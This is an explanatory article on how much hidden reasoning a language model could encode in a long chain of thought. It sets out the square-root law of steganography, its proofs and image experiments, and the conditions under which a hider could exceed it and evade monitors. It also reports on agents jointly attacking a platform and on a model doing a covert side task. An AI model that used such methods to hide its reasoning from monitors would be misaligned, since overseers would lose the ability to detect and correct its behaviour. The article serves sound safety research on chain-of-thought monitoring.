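# How much reasoning can a language model hide in a long chain of thought? The square-root law and its limits

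## What can be hidden in a chain of thought, and what would it mean to detect it?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes for itself while working towards an answer. AI developers read these texts, mostly with the help of other programs, for signs that a model is doing something it should not. The reading can fail if a model hides information in its choice of words, so that an ordinary-looking text carries something else besides. Hiding messages in this way is the subject of steganography, a field much older than language models, and one of its results bears directly on the problem. According to the square-root law, an imperfect hiding method can keep only about √n hidden bits undetected in a text of length n. A text a hundred times as long would then have room for only ten times as much, and long chains of thought would be safer, token for token, than short ones. (A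 token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write.)

### Why developers read chains of thought

The first chains of thought came from prompting: people asked a model to think out loud, and its answers got better. Today's reasoning models learn the habit in training. Developers reward the final answer and mostly leave the text before it alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with signatories from most of the large AI labs, point out a useful side effect. The chain of thought may contain things that training discourages in the answer itself, such as an intention to misbehave. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks have in fact written "Let's hack" before doing so. A monitor, meaning the person or program that reads transcripts for signs of trouble, can then block the action, put a safer one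 in its place or pass the case on for a closer look. (A transcript is everything a model wrote in one run, including its chain of thought.)

A model may write down incriminating reasoning partly because it tends to write its reasoning out, a tendency that could change. But on hard tasks it may have to, because of how transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, work. A transformer produces each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only through the token the model writes, which enters at the bottom on the next step. So a calculation with enough steps that depend on one another has to pass through the text at some point, using it as working memory.

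Korbak and colleagues combine this with a second claim and call the result the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand what is there. The architecture guarantees the first part, at least for ordinary transformers. The second part is an observed tendency. Models learn from human writing and go on using words roughly as humans do, but Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the architecture prevents a model from giving the same words quite different meanings. The concern about steganography is that this second part could fail.

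The first half may be weakening too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts further decreases as models become more intelligent.

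Length matters because agents, models that act over many steps with tools, now write so much. According to *More compute, more capability* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a skilled human a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and billions on a week's work. Those counts include text the agent only read, so the chain of thought is only part of them, but no human reads at that scale. When outside investigators examined how OpenAI's agents had jointly attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they had about 1,300 "extremely long" transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

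### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard example of steganography in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through a warden. He will put them in solitary confinement if he notices any encrypted text, so they must hide the plan in a message that looks innocent. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) adds the usual assumption from cryptography that the warden knows the method, so the prisoners' safety depends entirely on a secret key they have managed to share.

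Simmons had a real, then-classified case in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor was supposed to report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to ask what else the other's equipment might hide in its permitted signals. An AI developer is in a similar position, wanting the model to produce text but needing to know what else might be hidden in it.

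The cover is the innocent-looking text or image, and the payload is the number of hidden bits the receiver can recover from it. For language models, there are two cases, depending on who the receiver is.

| Role | In the prison | A model writing for its own later steps | A model writing for another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice | The model at an early point in the run | The first model |
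| Receiver | Bob | The same model further on, with its earlier text as input | A second model, or a copy of the first |
| Monitor | The warden | Whoever or whatever reads the transcript | Whoever or whatever reads the traffic |
| Cover | A harmless letter | Reasoning about the assigned task | A message, a report or a piece of code |
| Payload | The bits of the escape plan | The bits of an intermediate result | The bits of whatever the second model is to learn |
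| Key | A secret agreed beforehand | Something in the model's weights, if anything | A convention from shared training, if any |

The key is the row that is hard to match to a language model. Alice and Bob could agree on a key in private before their arrest. A model has the same weights (the numbers that training sets) at both ends of its chain of thought, so they seem like an ideal shared secret. But the developer also has the weights and can run the model on any text. Anything secret in them is secret only because nobody knows how to find it.

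The cover also differs from the classical setting, where Alice slightly alters an existing picture or letter. A model writes its cover from scratch, so a monitor has no original to compare it with. At best, the monitor has access to the cover distribution, which gives the probability that the model would produce each possible text if it were hiding nothing.

### Messages, codes and omissions

"Hiding something in the chain of thought" can mean several things, which differ a good deal in how hard they are and in what a monitor could notice. The distinctions here follow *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026). All the examples use the same harmless task, in which a lamp starts off, someone flips its switch a number of times, and the model has to keep track of whether the lamp is on.

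In hidden messaging, the model puts information it already has into innocuous text. Suppose it knows from its instructions that a lamp is on. It writes a soup recipe that begins with onions, but would have begun with carrots if the lamp had been off. A receiver who knows the convention learns one bit, which the model did not have to work out because it was in the instructions.

Encoded reasoning is step-by-step reasoning in a form that the monitor cannot read, whether or not it looks innocent. For example, the model might write "blip" for on and "blop" for off, adding one word after each flip and using each word to work out the next. Schulz and colleagues reserve the term for cases like this one, where the model does not try to disguise its reasoning. A monitor cannot tell what the words mean but can see at once that something is odd. That may be enough for a developer, who can refuse to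 deploy a model that writes gibberish.

Steganographic reasoning combines the two. The model writes its soup recipe, and the choice of vegetable in each sentence records the state of the lamp after one more flip. To continue, the model has to recover the last state from its own recipe, work out the next one, and find a vegetable that records it and still belongs in the soup. If it worked out all the states internally and only copied them into the recipe, that would be hidden messaging. Steganographic reasoning would do the most damage to the case for monitoring, because it lets a model use the text as working memory while the monitor sees only a soup recipe. Schulz and colleagues know of no production model that does it, and OpenAI has seen no evidence of it in GPT-6 Astra. These reports are only as reliable as the tests behind them, which steganography is meant to evade.

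All three differ from an unfaithful chain of thought, which leaves out the real reasons for an answer without encoding them anywhere. A model might choose an answer because the user hinted at it, then write a derivation without mentioning the hint. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), a model trained for the experiment carried out a covert side task while its visible reasoning dealt only with the main one. Such a text has no payload, so even a perfect detector of hidden messages would correctly find nothing. The model did the real reasoning in its internal activations, or did hardly any. Davies and Bearman accordingly count unfaithful, encoded and illegible chains of thought as separate threats to monitoring. A limit on hidden bits does not protect against omission. The difficulty of the task does limit omission, since a model can leave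 out only the reasoning that it can do without writing.

### How well could any detector do?

Anderson and Petitcolas describe the aim of steganography as concealing that a message exists, whereas cryptography conceals only its content. The monitor therefore succeeds as soon as it detects that a text has a payload, even if it never recovers the payload. Detection is a statistical test that labels each text "clean" or "suspicious". We write α for the probability that the test labels a clean text "suspicious" (a false alarm) and β for the probability that it labels a text with a payload "clean" (a missed detection).

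A monitor can easily avoid either error by making more of the other. For example, it misses nothing if it flags every transcript. If it ignores the text and flags 5% of transcripts at random, it has α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, and any such guessing gives α + β = 1. Reading the text helps a monitor only if it brings the sum below 1.

How far below it can go depends on two probability distributions: P_C, the cover distribution, and P_S, the distribution of texts with a payload, averaged over the messages and keys that the monitor does not know. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, taken over all possible texts x:

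TV = ½ Σ |P_C(x) − P_S(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. The best possible test achieves α + β = 1 − TV.

Suppose a model that is hiding nothing writes "however" half the time and "but" the other half, and a crude hiding method shifts this to 60% and 40%. The total variation distance for a single choice is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The lowest α + β a monitor can achieve from one such word is therefore 0.9, only slightly better than the 1 it would get by guessing.

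Entropy measures how unpredictable the cover is, and so how much room it offers:

H(P_C) = −Σ P_C(x) log₂ P_C(x)

A hiding method that leaves the cover distribution unchanged cannot carry more bits, on average, than the entropy of the cover. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit. If the model writes "but" 99 times out of 100, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the choice can hide very little.

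Total variation distance is awkward to compute for long texts, because there is no simple way to add it up from token to token. Relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is another measure of how far two distributions differ, and it does add up when the pieces of a text are independent:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) ln [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the single choice between "however" and "but", it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 nats.

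In 1998 Anderson and Petitcolas complained that steganography had no theory comparable to the one Claude Shannon gave cryptography. The same year Christian Cachin proposed a definition of security that people still use. A hiding method is ε-secure if D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ε, and perfectly secure if ε = 0. Under perfect security, text has the same distribution with or without a payload, so no monitor can do better than guess.

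The definition is useful because it leads to a bound on every detector. A detector, however clever, turns a text into a verdict, and no processing of data can increase the relative entropy between two distributions. The relative entropy between the verdicts on clean texts and the verdicts on texts with a payload is therefore at most ε. Written out, this is

α ln [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) ln [(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε

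For a monitor that never raises a false alarm, the inequality reduces to β ≥ e^(−ε). With ε = 0.02 it would miss at least 98% of the texts with a payload. If the developer puts up with false alarms on 5% of clean texts, the monitor can still catch no more than about 11%. A cruder form, which follows from a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, is easier to handle:

α + β ≥ 1 − √(ε/2)

The bound holds even for a monitor that has unlimited computing power and knows both distributions exactly, but doesn't have the key. A real monitor has much less computing power and knowledge, so it will do worse. When the relative entropy is large, the bound no longer forces errors, but a particular monitor may still miss everything because it looks at the wrong feature of the text.

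If the model chooses between "however" and "but" a hundred times, independently, with the same shift to 60%, the relative entropy grows a hundredfold, to about 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then no longer gives a positive lower bound on α + β. A monitor that flags every transcript with 56 or more uses of "however" raises a false alarm on about 14% of clean transcripts and misses about 18% of the shifted ones, so α + β falls from 0.9 for a single choice to about 0.3. The hider also gains, because it has a hundred places to hide information instead of one and could make the shift at each of them smaller. Every extra token gives the hider more room and the monitor more evidence, so how much can be hidden in a long chain of thought depends on which grows faster.

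## Why would the undetected payload grow only with the square root of length?

In 1996, Ross Anderson suspected that a monitor's evidence would grow faster than the amount a hider could conceal. He reasoned in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that a monitor who sees more text can estimate its normal statistics more accurately, so the hider has to change bits at a lower rate to stay safe. "The rate might even tend to zero," he wrote. He based this on the central limit theorem, according to which the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve. The width of that curve grows only with the square root of the number of quantities, which is where the square root in the law comes from.

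Anderson did not work out how quickly the rate would have to fall. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) says he found his first experimental hint of a square-root law in 2004, conjectured the law in 2005 and first proved it in 2006, for a payload spread over many separate covers. Korzhik, Morales-Luna and Nebaeva (2012) say they had already published a square-root law in 2005.

### The law for independent bits

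*Imperfect Stegosystems*, Filler's 2011 doctoral dissertation, starts with the simplest possible cover, a string of n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. In a text, each bit could stand for a choice between two interchangeable words, with 1 for "however" and 0 for "but". The hider uses the key to select a fraction γ of the positions and replaces the bits there with its own, which are 1 with probability q. The method would be perfectly secure if q equaled p, but the square-root law is about imperfect methods, so q differs from p.

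The monitor can't tell which positions the hider used, so for the monitor every bit in the text is now 1 with probability p + γ(q − p). In the earlier example, "however" shifts from 50% to 60% if p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and the hider replaces a quarter of the bits (γ = 0.25).

For a single bit, the relative entropy between clean text and text with a payload is

p ln [p / (p + γ(q − p))] + (1 − p) ln [(1 − p) / (1 − p − γ(q − p))]

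When γ is small, we can expand both logarithms in powers of γ. The terms proportional to γ cancel, because a 1 becomes more likely by exactly as much as a 0 becomes less likely. What remains starts with γ². Summed over all n bits, this gives

D(P_C‖P_S) ≈ nγ²(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p))

The law follows from the square on γ. The payload is proportional to nγ, the number of replaced bits, but the evidence is proportional to nγ². A hider that halves γ gives up half its payload and leaves only a quarter of the evidence. If the text becomes a hundred times as long, the hider can keep the evidence at its old level by dividing γ by ten, and it then replaces ten times as many bits in total. For a budget of ε nats, the number of bits it can replace is

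nγ = √(2p(1 − p)εn) / |p − q|

By the earlier bound on detectors, this budget protects the hider against any monitor without the key.

To complete the proof, Filler has to show that a hider that goes well beyond √n gets caught, and for this he needs only one monitor that succeeds. His monitor counts the 1s. Suppose q is larger than p. A clean text has np of them on average, and a text with a payload has nγ(q − p) more. The monitor puts its threshold halfway between the two averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity strays from its average by t or more with a probability of at most its variance divided by t². The variance of the count in clean text is np(1 − p), so with t equal to half the gap

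false alarm rate ≤ 4p(1 − p) / (nγ²(p − q)²)

The bound on the miss rate is the same, except that the variance of a bit in the altered text replaces p(1 − p). Both bounds go to zero if nγ² grows without limit, which happens whenever γ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. For example, a hider that replaces n^(3/4) bits has a rate of n^(−1/4), which goes to zero as the text gets longer, but more slowly than 1/√n. In a long enough text, the monitor will detect this hider almost every time and almost never raise a false alarm.

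If γ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the relative entropy goes to zero and no monitor can do much better than guessing. If γ is c/√n for a constant c, the relative entropy approaches c²(p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)) and the hider's risk of detection stays the same at every length.

### A worked example

If p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, clean text has "however" and "but" equally often, while the hider's own choices are "however" nine times out of ten. With a budget of 0.02 nats, the hider can replace 0.25√n bits by the formula, which is 25 in a text with 10,000 such choices and 250 in a text with a million.

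Each replaced bit carries less than one bit of payload, because a choice with odds of 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The payload is therefore about 12 bits in the shorter text and 117 in the longer one. At eight bits per character, 117 bits can hold 14 characters of ordinary writing.

By Pinsker's inequality, the false alarm and miss rates of any monitor add up to at least 1 − √(0.02/2) = 0.9 at either length. The count of 1s shows why length makes no difference. The table compares the hider that keeps to its budget with one that replaces 0.25% of the bits at every length.

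| Choices in the text (n) | Random variation in the count of 1s (one standard deviation) | Replaced bits within budget | Extra 1s | Replaced bits at a fixed rate | Extra 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 250 | 100 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 |

The hider that keeps to its budget always adds a fifth of a standard deviation to the count. Counting is the best possible test for independent bits, and here it reduces the sum of the two error rates to about 0.92. A monitor that flags 5% of clean texts would catch about 7% of the texts with a payload.

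The fixed-rate hider starts out equally safe. At a million choices, it adds two standard deviations, and the monitor's error rates sum to about 0.32. At a hundred million, it adds twenty standard deviations, and the monitor makes almost no mistakes.

This contradicts an intuition Anderson described in the same paper. He imagined Alice hiding one bit in each frame of an uncompressed video, in a pixel that a shared key selects, and expected the noise in the picture to hide it completely. But one bit per frame is a fixed rate, so a long enough video will reveal that Alice is hiding something unless her bits exactly match the statistics of the pixels they replace.

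### Why clever coding adds a logarithm

So far the hider has only written its message into positions that the key selected, but it can also convey information by choosing which positions to alter. Suppose it may alter at most one bit in a block of 1,023. It can alter any one of the bits or none, and these 1,024 possibilities are enough to convey ten bits. The receiver never sees the original block, but it can recover the ten bits with a suitable error-correcting code (Filler mentions simple Hamming codes).

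A hider that can make about √n alterations without being detected can make one in each block of about √n positions. The choice of position within a block can carry about log₂ √n bits, or half of log₂ n, so the payload grows like √n·log n instead of √n.

Filler gets the same result by counting patterns. There are at most 2^(n·h(γ)) ways to alter up to γn of the n bits, where h(γ) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities γ and 1 − γ. With 25 alterations among 10,000 bits, the choice of pattern can encode at most about 249 bits of information, and with 250 among a million, about 3,350. These figures are not directly comparable with the 12 and 117 bits of the worked example, because an altered bit leaves more evidence than a replaced one, which keeps its old value half the time. When the text becomes a hundred times as long, the ceiling rises by a factor of about 13.5, compared with ten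 under the plain square-root law. The ceiling per position still falls, from 0.025 bits to 0.0034.

The square-root law limits the number of changes, and the payload can be larger than that by a factor of log n. This extra factor depends on the receiver getting the text exactly as the hider wrote it. Covert radio transmission obeys a square-root law without the log n factor, and *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes the difference to noise on the radio channel. A model reads its own earlier tokens without such noise, so the log n factor would apply to any model that could do the coding.

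### Covers with memory

Words depend on the words before them, so independent bits are a poor model of text. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved the law for covers that are stationary Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it, in the same way all along the chain. The symbols can come from any finite alphabet. The hider changes each symbol independently, with probabilities proportional to γ, using a method that is not perfectly secure. Under these conditions the result is the same as for independent bits. If γ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, some monitor succeeds almost every time, and if it shrinks faster, every monitor's accuracy falls toward chance.

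The monitor in this proof counts pairs of neighbouring symbols. For example, a writer might use "however" and "but" equally often, while rarely using the same one twice in a row. A hider that inserts the two words in equal numbers without looking at their neighbours keeps each word's count normal but produces too many repeats. Filler shows that any imperfect method of this kind shifts the frequency of at least one pair. The random variation in a pair's count still grows only like √n, because symbols far apart in the chain are almost independent. The shift therefore compares with the variation as before. The hider's half of the proof also holds, because the relative entropy is at most a constant times nγ².

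A hider could try to evade this monitor by preserving the frequencies of all pairs. Filler expects that doing so would disturb longer patterns, and that a monitor could detect the disturbance by treating groups of symbols as the units of the cover. This argument is about what is likely in practice and is not part of the theorem.

### The root rate

A square-root law gives the shape of a curve but no actual number of bits. That depends on the constant in front of √n, which Filler calls the root rate. To calculate it he uses Fisher information, which measures how quickly the probabilities of different texts start to change when the hider raises γ from zero. If P_γ(x) is the probability of text x when the hider replaces a fraction γ, the Fisher information at γ = 0 is

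I_n = Σ P_C(x) [d ln P_γ(x)/dγ]²

For small γ, the relative entropy is about ½γ²I_n. In a long text, I_n is close to n times a constant I, the Fisher information per symbol. For independent bits, I = (p − q)²/(p(1 − p)), which gives the formula we started from.

Suppose each replaced symbol carries b bits of payload. A hider with a budget of ε nats can then hide

payload = r√(2εn), where r = b/√I

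Here r is the root rate, which leaves out the budget and so depends only on the cover and the hiding method. In the worked example b is 0.47 and √I is 0.8, so r is 0.59. The budget of 0.02 nats multiplies this by 0.2, giving a payload of 0.12√n. A hider willing to take more risk has to quadruple its budget to double its payload.

The root rate can vary greatly with the quality of the hider's imitation. In the next table, only that quality changes, while p stays at 0.5 and the budget at 0.02 nats.

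| Probability that the hider's bit is 1 (q) | Root rate (r) | Payload in 10,000 choices | Payload in 1,000,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 12 bits | 117 bits |
| 0.6 | 4.9 | 97 bits | 971 bits |
| 0.51 | 50 | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 0.501 | 500 | 10,000 bits | 100,000 bits |

All four hiders obey the square-root law, but the best imitator hides more than 800 times as much as the worst. It can replace every one of 10,000 bits and still stay within its budget. Up to that length, its payload grows in proportion to the text, and the law limits it only in longer texts. A developer therefore needs an estimate of the root rate as well as the exponent to tell whether a particular chain of thought is long enough for the law to help.

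For Markov covers, Filler derives an exact formula for I. One part depends only on the cover and describes how sensitive it is to each kind of change, and the other depends only on which changes the hiding method makes. The formula let him rank hiding methods for images without building a detector for each. Ker has also estimated Fisher information directly from real images, though he describes the computational challenges as considerable.

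### Experiments with images

Nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, still considers the law a robust rule of thumb. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) provide the main evidence in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*. They used three hiding methods to put payloads of different sizes in digital images of different sizes, then measured how well four kinds of detector could find them. They report "close accordance" with a square-root law.

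Filler reprints one of their results, for JPEG images. A JPEG file stores a picture as a list of coefficients, and n is the number of non-zero ones, excluding those that set the average brightness of each block. For each n, the experimenters searched for the largest payload that left the detector with a given average error, which is the average of its false alarm and miss rates. They plotted payload against n on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The slope was 0.532 for an average error of 10% and 0.535 for 25%.

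Both slopes are slightly above one half. With an exponent of 0.53, an image a hundred times as large would hold between eleven and twelve times as much, instead of ten. The logarithm from clever coding would also raise the slope, but growth like √n·log n would give an exponent of about 0.59 over the plotted sizes, which run from roughly 16,000 to 250,000 coefficients. The measurements are closer to the plain square root, and far from the exponent of 1 that a fixed rate would give.

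By the late 2010s, hiders had learned to put their changes in the busy parts of a picture, and detectors used far more detailed statistics. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019), an Oxford student project that Ker supervised, repeated the JPEG experiment with these newer methods. Vlasov cropped 9,539 photographs from one camera and another 10,000 from seven cameras to a range of sizes, and let the payload grow with the number of pixels N according to four rules.

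With a constant payload, the detector became less accurate as the images got larger, and with a payload proportional to N it became more accurate. With payloads proportional to √N or √N·log N, its accuracy stayed roughly constant, as the law predicts, except on the smallest single-camera images, which Vlasov treated as an outlier.

Detection accuracy varied less with image size under the √N·log N rule than under the √N rule in both sets of photographs, and Vlasov concludes that the version with the logarithm describes modern hiding methods better. The experiment can hardly settle this, because the two rules gave such similar payloads. In the largest single-camera images, they differed by only about 5% (105,378 bits for √N and 111,089 for √N·log N). Vlasov also ran the detector only once for each combination and gives no error bars. The contrast with proportional growth is much easier to trust,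 because that rule would have given 158,067 bits.

Tests with neural networks gave a different result. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023), in *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images*, cropped photographs to several sizes, choosing crops that were about as easy to hide data in as the whole picture. They first set the payloads by the √n·log n rule and trained a network to detect them at each of the two smallest sizes. The networks were 69% accurate on images of 256 by 256 pixels and 62% accurate on images of 512 by 512. Accuracy would have been equal if the rule were right, so the larger images could have carried more than it allowed.

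The researchers then adjusted the payloads by trial and error until another network was about equally accurate, between 76% and 77%, at every size. This took 0.4 bits per pixel in the smallest images, 0.32 in those with four times as many pixels and 0.29 in those with sixteen times as many. The total payload therefore grew as the number of pixels to the power of 0.84 over the first step up in size and 0.93 over the second, which is close to proportional growth.

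Planolles and colleagues suggest that their images did not meet the law's assumptions of great length and independence. Their payloads were certainly dense, at about 0.02 bits per pixel in Vlasov's middle-sized single-camera images, whereas the law describes what happens when changes are rare. The detectors may also be part of the explanation. According to the theorems, some monitor will catch a hider whose payload grows faster than √n, but a particular network may not use the extra evidence in a larger image. Against such a network, a hider can exceed that rate without raising its risk.

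## Which assumptions does the law need, and what happens without them?

Filler's proof assumes that the changes are independent, the cover is a stationary first-order Markov chain, the hiding method is imperfect, and any symbol in the cover can follow any other. The set-up also assumes that the monitor knows the cover distribution and that the key is long enough to scatter the changes at random. In a 2017 paper on the law, Ker warned that the theorem had until then covered only artificial models far from real media. Depending on which assumption fails, the payload may still grow like √n, grow in proportion to the length of the text, or not grow at all.

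### A trace that stays the same size

A hider that leaves no trace is perfectly secure, and its payload can grow in proportion to n, up to the entropy of the cover. Filler worked out when independent changes can be perfectly secure. Suppose a hider only swaps words within fixed pairs, such as "however" with "but" and "big" with "large". If clean text chooses within each pair as if by tossing a fair coin, the swaps leave the distribution unchanged, and every choice can carry a full bit. Filler's own example is a common method for images that swaps each brightness value with a fixed neighbouring value. It leaves no trace if the pixels are independent and the two values in each pair are equally common.

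According to Filler's theorem, if repeated changes can turn any symbol into any other, the only safe cover is a series of independent symbols with one particular set of frequencies. In the earlier example of replaced bits, this is clean text with p = q. Changes of this kind always leave a trace in a cover with memory.

Filler proves that zero Fisher information implies perfect security when changes are independent. This rules out a middle case in which the Fisher information is zero but a later term in the expansion is not. In that case, the evidence could grow like nγ⁴ instead of nγ², and a hider could make about n^(3/4) changes undetected.

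The law also requires the trace to stay the same size as the text gets longer. In the worked example, q stayed at 0.9 while p was 0.5, but a hider could learn p by observing clean text. After N observed choices, its estimate is typically off by about √(p(1−p)/N). If it uses this estimate as q, the relative entropy averages about nγ²/(2N). A hider that has observed as much clean text as it writes (N = n) can therefore replace a fifth of all bits, at any length, within a budget of 0.02 nats. Its payload grows in proportion to n, even though its imitation is never perfect. If it stops learning, the square-root law applies again once n is much larger than N. In 2010 Ker listed hiders with "learning behaviour" among the possible extensions of the law.

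### Independent changes

Even simple hiders don't make their changes quite independently. If the payload has a fixed size, a change in one position makes a change in any other slightly less likely. Ker reports that the law still holds for a hider that picks exactly m of the n positions at random.

Strong dependence between the hider's changes can break the square-root law. Suppose a hider leaves 98% of its texts untouched and replaces every bit in the other 2%. The relative entropy between clean texts and this mixture is at most −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats, the same budget as before. But with a million choices per text and q = 0.9, the average payload is about 9,400 bits instead of 117, and it grows in proportion to n. However, a monitor will catch nearly every text that has a payload. The relative entropy is low only because such texts are rare. The square-root law applies to a hider that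 needs each text with a payload to pass as clean.

A hider would be perfectly secure if it coordinated its changes so that every word had the right probability, given all the words before it.

### Covers that forget

Filler assumes that any symbol in the chain can follow any other. This ensures that the influence of one symbol on a later one shrinks by at least a constant factor with every step, which both halves of his proof require.

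If some pairs never occur in clean text, independent changes are much easier to detect. Suppose clean text never has "however" twice in a row, and one in four replaced bits creates such a repeat. The monitor needs to find only one repeat to detect the changes. A text with nγ replaced bits has no repeats with a probability of about e^(−nγ/4), so the relative entropy is at least nγ/4, which is proportional to γ instead of γ². Within a budget of 0.02 nats, the hider can replace at most 0.08 bits per text on average, or one bit in every twelve or thirteen texts, regardless of their length.

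The law also holds for some covers that aren't first-order chains. Ker conjectured in 2010 that it holds for all Markov random fields with exponential forgetting. In a Markov random field, each symbol depends directly on a set of neighbours, which need not lie in a line. His 2017 paper extends the law to such fields, including chains whose transition probabilities vary from place to place and the Ising model, a grid from physics in which neighbouring sites tend to agree. A grid models a photograph better than a chain does, but it is still an artificial model.

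### What the monitor knows

Filler assumes the monitor knows the full cover distribution, though *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* acknowledges that in practice neither side does. Filler argues that the monitor doesn't need this knowledge, because the law applies whenever the monitor can build a working detector. For example, the monitor that counts 1s only needs to know how common they are in clean text.

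It can estimate this from samples. After N clean choices, its prediction for the number of 1s in a new text of n choices has a standard error of

√(p(1−p)n(1 + n/N))

With as many samples as the text has choices (N = n), the error is only √2 times the error with full knowledge, and the hider still gains only a constant factor. With 10,000 samples and a text of a million choices, the error is ten times the error with full knowledge. If N stays fixed while n keeps growing, the error and the number of changes this monitor will miss both become proportional to n. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) proves a result similar to the square-root law for monitors with imperfect knowledge of the cover.

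More samples do not help the monitor if clean texts differ from one another. Suppose each author has a fixed habit of choosing 1 with probability p, where p is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, and the monitor sees one text by an unknown author. A hider replaces 1% of the bits, and 90% of the replacements are 1s. This raises the author's apparent p by at most 0.005, far less than the differences between authors. The total variation distance is at most 0.025 at every length, so α + β never falls below 0.975. The payload is about 4,700 bits in a million choices and grows in proportion to n. This cover also violates the forgetting condition, because an author's first thousand words contain information about the habit behind all the later ones.

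### A key as long as the message

The law assumes that the monitor cannot tell which positions the hider has used. To scatter m changes over n positions completely at random, the hider and the receiver must agree on one of about n^m sequences of positions. For 250 changes among a million positions, this takes a key of nearly 5,000 bits, while the payload is only 117 bits. Ker found in 2009 that the square-root law can hold only if the key's length grows at least in proportion to m.

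A short key is vulnerable because a monitor with enough computing power can try every key. Suppose the key has 64 bits. For each of the 2^64 possible keys, the monitor counts the 1s at the 250 positions that the key selects. The average count is 125 in clean text and 225 in a text with a payload when the key is right. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever any key gives 210 or more, it misses about one in a thousand texts with a payload and falsely flags fewer than one in a hundred million clean texts. If the positions were instead chosen completely at random, the same hider would be nearly undetectable. By this reasoning, the key would need at least about 133 bits, which is the amount of evidence that 250 bits with odds of 90 to 10 give a monitor that has their positions.

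A real monitor could not try 2^128 keys, so an ordinary 128-bit cryptographic key may be enough in practice. The linear requirement isn't universal in theory either. Ker followed his 2009 paper with *The Square Root Law does not require a linear key*.

If sender and receiver have no key, for example because they are using the hidden channel to agree on one, a monitor can also attack by altering the text. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, proved that the number of errors needed to destroy such a channel grows no faster than √n. The monitor can therefore destroy a message hidden in a longer text by altering a smaller fraction of that text.

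### Hiding a signal in noise

Radio engineers have a related problem, called covert communication. A sender transmits to a receiver, and a listening monitor should not be able to tell whether the transmitter is on. The noise on the channel takes the place of the cover.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a square-root law for Gaussian noise. The power of a weak signal corresponds to γ. The information per transmission is proportional to the power, and the monitor's evidence is proportional to the power squared, so the sender can again hide about √n bits in total. If the payload grows faster than √n, either the monitor detects the signal or the receiver cannot decode the message, however long a key the sender and receiver share. The sender also needs to know something about the monitor's equipment.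 If it knows no lower bound on the monitor's noise, the payload has to grow more slowly than √n.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, found what determines whether the payload grows like √n or in proportion to n for channels with a finite set of signals and readings. Each signal, like silence, produces readings with some probability distribution. If no mixture of the other signals can reproduce the distribution for silence, the payload grows like √n, because using those signals a constant fraction of the time would shift the distribution of readings by a fixed amount, and the relative entropy would grow at least in proportion to n. If some mixture can reproduce it, the sender can use that mixture all the time, and the payload grows in proportion to n.

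For example, suppose that the receiver and the monitor see the same meter, which shows plus or minus at each moment.

| What the sender does | Probability of plus | Probability of minus |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sends signal A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sends signal B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the sender has only signal A, every use of it makes plus more common, and no mixture can correct this. Wang and colleagues' formula for the constant gives a payload of 0.65√(nδ) nats, where n is the number of moments and δ is the relative entropy budget. With δ = 0.02 and a million moments, this is about 133 bits.

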